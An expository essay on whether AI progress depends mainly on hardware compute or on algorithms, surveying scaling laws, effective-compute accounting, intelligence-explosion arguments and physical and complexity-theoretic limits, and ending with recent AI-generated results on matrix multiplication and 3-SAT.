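# Is the speed of AI progress set mainly by processing power or by algorithms?

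## The claim, and the measures used to test it

Artificial intelligence has improved because developers have run learning programs on more and faster chips, and because researchers have found methods that get more out of each unit of calculation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put growth in the computation behind leading models at four to five times a year since 2010. Most of the estimates they collect for gains from better methods fall between three and ten times a year.

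The dispute is over whether processing power or algorithms mainly set the speed of AI progress. A concrete version of the question is how fast AI would keep improving if the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing today.

Some researchers expect AI progress to slow sharply. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete successfully half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of this length. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the opposite possibility, a software intelligence explosion. Once AI systems can do AI research, they could find better algorithms that make them better researchers, and progress could accelerate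 without new hardware. The essay names a shortage of computing power as the best objection to this possibility.

Policy proposals already depend on the answer. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies cap the share of their computing power that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The delay would probably be shorter if algorithms can improve with little computing power.

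### Three claims

The statement that AI can improve only as fast as its hardware allows runs together three different claims.

The ceiling claim is that hardware sets a limit that no algorithm running on it can exceed. People usually support it by arguing that a program, however cleverly rearranged, can only redistribute the operations that the chip performs. The share claim is that growth in computing power accounts for most of the AI progress so far. The dependence claim is that algorithms improve quickly only while computing power grows. People who hold it often point out that learning systems, and the researchers who design them, find improvements by search and lucky accident, and that every trial uses computation.

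None of these claims implies another. Suppose a chip does limit how capable a program can be, and today's best programs reach a millionth of that limit. The ceiling claim is then true, yet better programs may have produced most of the past progress and may keep improving for decades without a new chip. A limit on capability affects the speed of progress only when programs come near it.

The share claim can also be true on its own. Suppose companies multiplied their computing power a hundredfold while mathematicians, who needed no computers and faced no final limit, made algorithms ten times better. Hardware would account for most of the past progress, but a freeze on chips would not affect the mathematicians' work.

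The reverse case illustrates the dependence claim. In it, better algorithms have produced nearly all the progress, but each came from experiments too large for the previous year's machines. If chips stopped improving, researchers would stop finding better algorithms, even though the existing chips could run far better programs if anybody knew how to write them.

### What counts as compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that hardware does. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Large training runs take 10²⁵ FLOP or more. A cluster of chips performing a billion billion operations per second would need about four months to do 10²⁵.

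A company uses training compute to build a final model, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models for customers or its own staff. The final training run can be a small part of the total. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that it used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the other 90%.

The division complicates the frozen-chips case, because training runs can still grow when the stock of chips is fixed. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that leading companies could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two just by moving chips from other uses. They could also try to buy or rent chips from everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced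 developers together probably still use less than half of the world total. So progress might look healthy for a while after a freeze even if the dependence claim is true. But the reserve is limited. A company that started from OpenAI's 2024 split and put all its research compute into one final run could make that run ten times larger. At fivefold a year, that is less than eighteen months of growth, and it would leave no compute for experiments.

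### What counts as an algorithm

"Algorithmic progress" in AI can mean an improvement in a model's architecture, optimiser or training recipe. The architecture is the pattern of calculations that turns an input into an output; most current language models use one called the transformer. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers as it works through its examples. The training recipe covers matters such as how large the model should be for a given amount of data and how precisely the chips should do their arithmetic. Developers choose all three, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished model follows, so the term differs from its use in ordinary computing, where an algorithm is an explicit procedure such as a method for sorting a list.

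The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much algorithms may matter. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong results on so little hardware to algorithms, including a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Differences in training data could also explain some of the gap.

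Researchers often count data together with algorithms because their effects are generally hard to separate from outside. A model that reaches an old score with less compute looks the same whether its developers improved the architecture or removed bad training text. Epoch AI's essay on the subject therefore uses the wider term "software progress", and suggests that "algorithmic progress" is a misnomer if most of the gains came from better data.

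Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from hardware progress, and the errors run in both directions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever-faster chips busy. If a company uses the same percentage of its chips' top speed as it did last year, an outside observer records growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, although that growth would have been useless without new software. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, produces the opposite error. As Epoch AI explains, the usual count includes only the small model's training. It omits the compute that went into the large model, whose contribution then looks like a gain in software.

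### A common unit

Researchers use scaling laws to compare the effects of chips and algorithms in the same unit. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its training compute, its size or its data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its error is usually measured as loss, which is high when the model gave the correct text a low probability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, so comparing algorithms by loss alone misses any progress made in that stage.

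A typical scaling law has the form

L = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. What matters is that the curve responds to multiplication. With b at 0.05, to take an illustrative value, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, whether the increase is from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵.

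A better algorithm shifts the scaling curve, so that a model reaches the same loss with less compute, C. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. A gain of 2× means the same loss with half the compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, which uses newer methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It finds from the 2025 scaling curve that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of a little over 3×.

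Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this gain. In Davidson's example, it rose tenfold in a year, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, with chips contributing a factor of three. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model (2025)* reports that several forecasting models use the same measure. A single number describes the gain accurately only if the old and new curves are parallel, but some algorithms are scale-dependent, so their benefit grows or shrinks as training compute increases.

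### Dividing the credit

Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year. How much of that growth is due to hardware?

Subtraction gives a different split between hardware and algorithms depending on which is added first. If hardware multiplies effective compute by 4 and algorithms multiply it by 3, effective compute rises from 1 unit to 12. Hardware accounts for 27% of that increase if it is added first, taking the total from 1 to 4, but 82% if it is added second, taking the total from 3 to 12.

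Logarithms remove the problem, because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 12 is the logarithm of 4 plus the logarithm of 3, in whichever order one adds them. Hardware's share is then

log 4 ÷ log 12 ≈ 56%

and algorithms have the other 44%. If algorithms gain 10× a year instead, effective compute grows 40×, and hardware's share falls to log 4 ÷ log 40, or about 38%, though not a single chip has gone missing. On this reckoning, with compute growing fourfold, the share claim is true if algorithms gain less than 4× a year and false if they gain more. Most published estimates lie between 3× and 10×, so the verdict turns on which estimate one trusts.

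Another reason to use logarithms is that measured ability seems to follow them. Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, each time compute rose by a given factor, the length of tasks a model could manage also rose by a roughly constant factor. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between models and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not treat the result as decisive.

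The 56% and 44% shares measure how much each input grew, but not why the algorithms grew. They therefore don't show that AI would keep 44% of its speed without new chips, which would follow only if algorithms still gained 3× a year without them.

Whitfill and colleagues give an exact version of the case in which they grew because of the chips. Write A for the level of algorithms and E for experiment compute. Their model makes the rate of discovery depend on both:

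dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β, which is positive, measures how much harder further gains become as algorithms improve. While E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. In the example, experiment and training compute grow in step. If their growth slows from 4× a year to 2×, which is half the speed in logarithms, algorithmic progress eventually slows from 3× a year to about 1.7×, and growth in effective compute slows from 12× to about 3.5×. Hardware's share is still 56%. If compute stops growing, algorithms continue to improve, but by a percentage that shrinks towards zero each year.

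The same record is consistent with a future software intelligence explosion. If AI systems took over the research and needed few extra chips, algorithms might gain far more than 3× a year after the freeze. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude this possibility by assuming that experiment compute is the only input that limits discovery. Their equation is therefore a precise statement of the dependence claim, but testing whether research works that way requires other evidence.

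The case for a ceiling starts from conceptual arguments about whether a program that rewrites itself can exceed the limits of its hardware. Proofs from physics and the theory of computation give upper bounds on what a fixed machine can do. Mathematical results and experiments on random search show how much computation it takes to find improvements by chance. For the share claim, the main source is statistics on past models, in which the effects of compute, data and algorithms are hard to separate. Controlled training experiments avoid some of this difficulty by changing one algorithm at a time, mostly at small scale. Economic models estimate how research would progress on fixed hardware, given assumptions about how well thinking can replace experiments. Reports from inside AI companies cover the newest systems, but outsiders can rarely check the figures.

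## Arguments that a self-improving program cannot exceed the limits of its hardware

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would design even better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good did not distinguish better programs from better chips, so his argument supports no view about hardware or algorithms without the added claim that a machine could improve greatly by rewriting its program alone.

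The usual argument that a self-improving program cannot exceed the limits of its hardware is that it can only redistribute the chip's operations. But the number of operations a task takes depends on the algorithm. A program that searches an alphabetical list of a million names from the top may need a million comparisons to find one of them. If it instead checks the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats, it needs at most 20. To defend the argument, one would have to show that the program already gets nearly as much as possible out of its operations.

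### Running faster and being more intelligent

A defender of the objection might answer that the better search has only found the same name sooner, and that speed is not intelligence. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) also separates the two in *The Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are human-level programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. At that rate speed would become infinite after four years, though physical limits would end the process before then. But the designers need not become more intelligent along the way, and Chalmers does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence.

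In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers how extra speed affects an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. If the agent and its surroundings speed up together, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better, though there may be a limit to what any agent can do with so little information. The improvement also depends on the agent's algorithm, since many AI methods give better answers when they run for longer but level off below the best possible. Hutter also questions whether one program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same answers but runs faster.

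Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog would be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives Kaj Sotala's reply that an AI, besides thinking faster, could form more powerful mental representations than people have. Both the example and the reply count against the view that hardware is what matters, because if speed cannot turn a dog into a chess player, whatever else it needs has to come from how the mind works and what it has learned.

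A compute-equivalent gain fully measures a redesign that only gives the same answers with fewer operations. But a redesign that lets a program represent something new may have no compute equivalent. If the new method's loss is already below L₀, the floor in the old method's scaling law, the old method cannot match it with any number of chips.

### How far away the ceiling is

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that self-modification must run out, starting from a formula in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

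dI/dt = O / R

If the effort that goes into improving a system rises in step with the system's intelligence, while its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement, stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, growth settles at a steady pace and there is no intelligence explosion. Benthall therefore tries to establish the recalcitrance of prediction, an ability on which most others depend.

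The model predictor follows Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D)

Benthall considers an agent that predicts by Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and revises these probabilities as it gets data. Benthall finds four ways to improve such an agent. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. A better prior would help, but Benthall holds that an agent has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data. Better data would also help and has no known limit, but a system cannot collect it by rewriting itself. Benthall concludes that a system trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that the people who regulate these may matter more than the people who design algorithms.

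Benthall twice says that the argument is not decisive, and its weakness is that it does not establish how far programs are from the limits. Applying Bayes's rule exactly requires summing over every hypothesis, which is infeasible for any rich set of hypotheses. Practical predictors therefore approximate, and on a fixed chip they have to trade accuracy against speed. A better algorithm gives more accuracy at the same speed, or more speed at the same accuracy, and the existence of a perfect calculation does not show how much improvement is left.

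The claim about priors is also too strong once a program can design a successor. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Brooks gives the example of convolutional networks, a standard design for labelling images, which engineers build to recognise an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thinks a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. In Benthall's terms, the engineers supplied a better prior, which they worked out from what they already knew about pictures. A program could do the same for its successor, using data it already has and no new chips.

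How soon a ceiling matters depends on the distance that Benthall leaves out. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold every year, and let H be the total factor still available. The savings then run out after

log H ÷ log 3 years

That is about two years if H is ten and about nineteen if H is a billion, though a best possible method exists in both cases. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a modelling paper, therefore treats the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity from the initial boost from automated research.

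Few dispute that a self-improving program has a ceiling. Yudkowsky (2013) defends the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but grants in a footnote that an AI's changes to its own code will at some point hit a ceiling. He claims that an AI can first make large gains from computing power it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

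Hutter's examples show why a limit can be close in one domain and remote in another. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a learner would soon find a perfect strategy and could improve no further. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but it requires so much computation that players can approach perfection indefinitely without reaching it. Hutter also describes a formal measure of general intelligence that runs from zero to one. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement. Hutter doubts that people are already near the top of that scale but cannot rule it out, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to an upper bound.

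Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power is implausible, even with better algorithms. He argues that bounded computing power keeps each individual's intelligence bounded, but this supports his forecast only if the bound is low.

Walsh bases the case for a limit on computational complexity, the study of how fast the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For some problems, the resources needed grow faster than any exponential improvement in performance could match, and no program can solve some others at all. So even a system that improved exponentially would fail at some tasks. Walsh concedes that these results mostly concern the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics, rough methods that usually work, though heuristics have limits too.

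The complexity argument also applies to adding hardware. If the computation a problem requires doubles with every item added, a company that doubles its chips can handle one more item. People face the same barriers, so a program limited by them could still be far more capable than any person. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that its intelligence would run away exponentially. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matches Walsh's six arguments with similar ones from his own earlier work, but still leans towards expecting runaway intelligence.

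Progress could also fade long before it reached any ceiling. Chalmers considers a sequence in which a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, these gains total only about 21%. Walsh thinks most AI systems have behaved somewhat like this, with easy improvements first and hard ones later. But improvements can be hard to find even without a shortage of chips, so this difficulty supports the dependence claim only if researchers overcome it by using more compute. Whitfill and colleagues build that assumption into their model of discovery, but Walsh and Chalmers do not argue for it.

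### The lesson of cheaper computation

An older hardware view rests on a historical observation by Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that AI systems tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, offers an explanation drawn from seventy years of research. Researchers who want results within a single project build their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, but computation gets exponentially cheaper, and general methods that can use it eventually outperform those programs by a large margin. In notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Nielsen names search and learning as the main general methods.

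Brooks published a reply within about a week, arguing that human ingenuity has moved to work that Sutton does not count. People design the architecture and the training procedure, and they assemble and label the data. The system suffers when they leave something out. Brooks cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, because nobody had built in the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. Brooks also warned that chips were improving more slowly and that training already cost more than most universities could afford. The largest developers have still multiplied their compute every year, as the figures from Cunningham and colleagues show.

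Sutton's history bears most directly on the claim about hardware's share of AI progress, but it cannot establish that claim. At any given date, the rival methods had the same generation of computers available, so the comparison shows which algorithms won as computers improved, but not how much of the total progress came from the computers. Search and learning are also algorithms, and people had to invent versions that kept improving with scale.

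A remark in Sutton's essay supports the view that AI could still progress if the world's supply of chips stopped growing. Sutton complains that most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to make progress. With a fixed supply of chips, that assumption would be correct. Sutton does not say how fast such progress would be, so the essay gives a reason to expect general methods to lose their main advantage but does not go as far as claiming that progress depends on more hardware.

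### When the software arrives late

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) respond to an argument they attribute to Moravec and others. The argument is that computers will become cheap enough to match the human brain's processing power, and researchers will then write human-level software within about two decades, so human-level AI will arrive before 2060. The premise about software is the doubtful one, since researchers could have a powerful enough machine without knowing how to program it. Chalmers (2010) likewise called software, not hardware, the biggest bottleneck.

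In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) writes that a billionfold increase in hardware and a twentyfold increase in people working in computer science since 1970 had brought no comparable leap in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspects that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that have to happen one after another. If so, ten thousand researchers working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten.

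The comparison with hardware is weaker evidence than it looks. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, as later measurements of language models suggest, a billionfold increase, which is nine tenfold increases, should produce nine moderate improvements. Faster machines may also shorten the experiments, in which case part of the wait for insights is a wait for hardware.

Shulman and Sandberg then ask what happens when human-level AI arrives. If software is the easy part, the AI arrives as soon as the hardware permits, on a machine that its builders can barely afford. They have few chips left over for extra copies, and further growth keeps pace with the supply of hardware. If software is the hard part, computers will have been powerful enough for years before anyone finds the missing algorithm. The AI's owners can then immediately use the large surplus of computing power, a "hardware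 overhang", to run many copies or much faster ones, so progress is slow for a long time and then very abrupt.

The late-software case contradicts the dependence claim, because the decisive discovery requires no additional chips. Hardware still matters, since the size of the surplus determines the size of the jump. The early history of deep learning fits the case poorly, because the basic idea existed before machines were powerful enough to use it well. Walsh attributes the advances of the years before 2016 largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which needed more processing power. He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that neural networks had not set records in recognising continuous speech earlier because they were not big enough.

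### Many small insights or a few large ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson's opening posts are often relevant to the hardware question, though they do not appeal to hardware. He imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy, and he asks why an investor should believe it.

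Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed much the same thing in 1962. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, far ahead of anyone else. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argues this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. AI Impacts, a research project, reports a later version of the same view, in which intelligence consists of many fairly specialised tools.

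Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart could not rewrite his own brain, whereas an AI could rewrite itself. He argued that every earlier improvement, from farming to science, had left the underlying machinery of thought unchanged. Hanson replied that this theory was untested and fitted history badly. It seemed to predict that the first human cultures sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three accelerations look similar in size.

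Hanson's argument supports none of the three claims. In his account, progress depends on accumulating many innovations, whatever chips their inventors use. It could become a hardware argument if AI systems replaced the large community of inventors, because every additional AI researcher would need a chip to run on. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, judges that Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms relative to scale. That judgment concerns the share claim, but Yudkowsky's position depends on what an AI could do with hardware it already had, not on how much hardware and algorithms each contributed in the past.

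In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks whether each improvement to an AI makes possible more than one further improvement of equal value. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others and the count doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have levelled off.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as his main evidence that a self-improving program could exceed the limits of its hardware. Selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, and the fossil record shows no sign that each gain in intelligence took ten times longer than the last. Their brains only quadrupled in size over about five million years. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms, and that a mind able to improve its own algorithms would improve faster and faster.

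This is good evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, but weaker evidence against the dependence claim. Evolution found those algorithms by testing them in living animals over millions of years, and the fourfold growth of the brain doesn't include the resources used in that search. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects more generally that philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. The assumption that most needs support is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system can design a proportionately more intelligent successor.

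Yudkowsky also argues that small hardware could hold algorithms back. If our ancestors' brains had been limited to the size of a spider's, each improvement in the brain's algorithms would have brought a much smaller advantage. With a thousandth of the advantage, an improvement would never evolve, rather than just taking longer. Similarly, a method that makes everything a company does 1% better is worth a million dollars to a company worth a billion, but not to one worth ten million. Some better algorithms may likewise bring too little benefit to be noticed, or to be worth paying for, until somebody has a large enough machine to run them on.

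## What physics and the theory of computation prove

The weakest form of the ceiling claim follows from counting. A computer with M bits of memory can hold at most 2^M different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of those programs gets the best score the machine can get on any fixed test. This is true even of Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip with about 1.5 trillion bits of memory, though the number of possible programs is enormous. We can't tell from this count which program is best, or whether it is slightly better than today's programs or a million times better.

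Finding the ceiling requires knowing the most operations a machine can perform and the fewest a task requires. Physicists have found limits on the number of operations any possible machine can perform, but complexity theorists have found the minimum for only a few tasks, all much simpler than what people want AI to do.

### Energy and speed

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

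E = k · T · ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A B200 chip performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, so each operation uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough energy to erase about 150 million bits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers erases far fewer, even counting all its intermediate results. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum energy. Even the minimum is avoidable in principle. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing.

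In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd derived a limit that also applies to reversible computers. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram laptop that used its entire mass as energy. By E = mc², it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Even if each operation on a B200 counts as a thousand of Lloyd's elementary steps, the chip is about 10³² times slower than this laptop. Nobody will build the laptop, because it would run at roughly 600 million degrees.

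Both limits concern chips that engineers might one day make. They do not affect a program running on an existing chip, because the chip's design restricts it to far fewer operations than physics allows.

### The brain

People often cite the human brain as evidence that software could improve a great deal. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates the brain's computation in several ways, including by counting signals. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, every second. If imitating each crossing takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating all of them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

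Another way to estimate the brain's computation uses Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most that many operations a second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

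The brain's low power use is weak evidence about algorithms, because operations per joule measure the efficiency of hardware. The comparison also depends on how much computation the brain does. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets about 22 times as many operations per joule as a B200 chip. At 10¹⁷ it gets about 2,000 times as many, and at 10¹³ the chip is more efficient.

A B200 is faster than Carlsmith's middle estimate of the speed needed to match a person. If that estimate is right, the chip needs only the right program and enough memory. But the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing one byte for each would take the memory of more than 500 B200s.

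The same comparison applies to learning. A person has lived about 6 × 10⁸ seconds by age 20. In that time, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of a 10²⁵-FLOP training run. This suggests that learning methods could need much less computation, though a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and people and language models do not learn the same things. Carlsmith's middle estimate could also be a hundred times too low, in which case the brain would perform more computation than the training run.

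The brain is therefore some evidence against a low ceiling, but not against the dependence claim, because it does not show what finding a better algorithm would require.

### Sorting

For some tasks, complexity theorists have proved that no new algorithm can save much more work. The standard example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Three names can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can produce only four patterns of results, too few to tell six orders apart. Any method therefore needs at least three comparisons in the worst case.

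The argument works for a list of any length. There are n! possible orders of n items, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n, and k comparisons can tell at most 2^k of them apart. So

2^k ≥ n!, which means k ≥ log₂ n!

Sorting a million names by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from 1945 that repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than about 19 million. No designer, however intelligent, can reduce that maximum by more than 2.5%. The same reasoning shows that repeatedly halving an alphabetical list is the best possible way to search it by comparisons.

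But the proof covers only programs that sort items by comparing them with each other. Radix sort puts numbers into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles in order, and repeats this for each earlier digit. It sorts a million six-digit numbers in six passes without comparing any two of them. A designer can sometimes avoid a proved limit by using an operation that the proof doesn't cover.

### Matrix multiplication

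Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, accounts for most of the arithmetic in training and running a language model. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns each uses n³ multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every level. If a matrix can be halved k times, Strassen's method takes 7^k multiplications where the textbook method takes 8^k. For an n-by-n matrix, that reduces the number of multiplications from n³ to about n^2.81.

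Later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many expected the true value to be 2, which is the lowest possible because the product matrix alone has n² entries. In early October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists the proof as part of a release of solutions to 372 open problems.

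OpenAI's proof did not construct the algorithm, but Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) both did by the end of the month. Pass's algorithm repeats one fixed saving at every level, as Strassen's does, but divides the matrix into many more blocks. As an illustration, a division into 16 rows and 16 columns of blocks would reach an exponent of 9/4 if it needed only 512 block multiplications instead of 4,096.

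In November OpenAI's AI proved that no algorithm can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. In Maier's outline of the proof, a faster algorithm would make it possible to compress a certain kind of network of calculations repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a minimum that OpenAI's AI had proved separately. This is impossible, so no faster algorithm exists. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

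For two matrices with n = 10,000, the textbook count, n³, is 10¹², while n^2.25 is 10⁹, a thousandfold saving before constant factors. No later method can improve the exponent. The new theorem also gives a minimum for every size, n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million here, so no method can cut the textbook count by more than a factor of 2,000. An exponent of 2 would have allowed a factor of about 10,000.

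Whether this helps real training depends on the constant factors. Suppose the new method takes c · n^2.25 operations. It takes fewer than n³ operations only when n is larger than c^(4/3). If c is 1,000, the methods break even at n = 10,000. If c is a billion, they break even at n = 10¹², and a matrix of that size has 10²⁴ entries, far more than all the world's AI chips could store. By comparison, the basic width of the matrices in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is 16,384. Pass describes the constants as enormous and calls the algorithm "galactic", the field's term for a method that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

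Developers rarely use even Strassen's method, whose constant factors are small. One round of it removes an eighth of the multiplications but requires more additions and data movement, and AI chips have special circuits for the textbook method. So the proof of a possible thousandfold saving has not made any training run cheaper.

The theorem also limits only one step of the work. A developer can still design a model that needs fewer or smaller matrix multiplications, as DeepSeek did with its mixture-of-experts architecture. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the compute it takes to predict text, write software or train a model to a given level of ability, so there is no proved limit against which to compare current algorithms for those tasks.

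### Conjectured limits that fell

When complexity theorists cannot prove a limit, they often assume one and work out what follows. Several of the best-known assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

The most important conjecture was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. There are 2^n assignments to try, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better methods have reduced this to about 1.31^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. If so, better algorithms could slow the growth, but the work would still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

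OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving out a factor that matters little, as

2^(O(n · log log n ÷ √log n))

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any positive c, however small, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Refuting the hypothesis also refutes a stronger version about similar puzzles with longer conditions.

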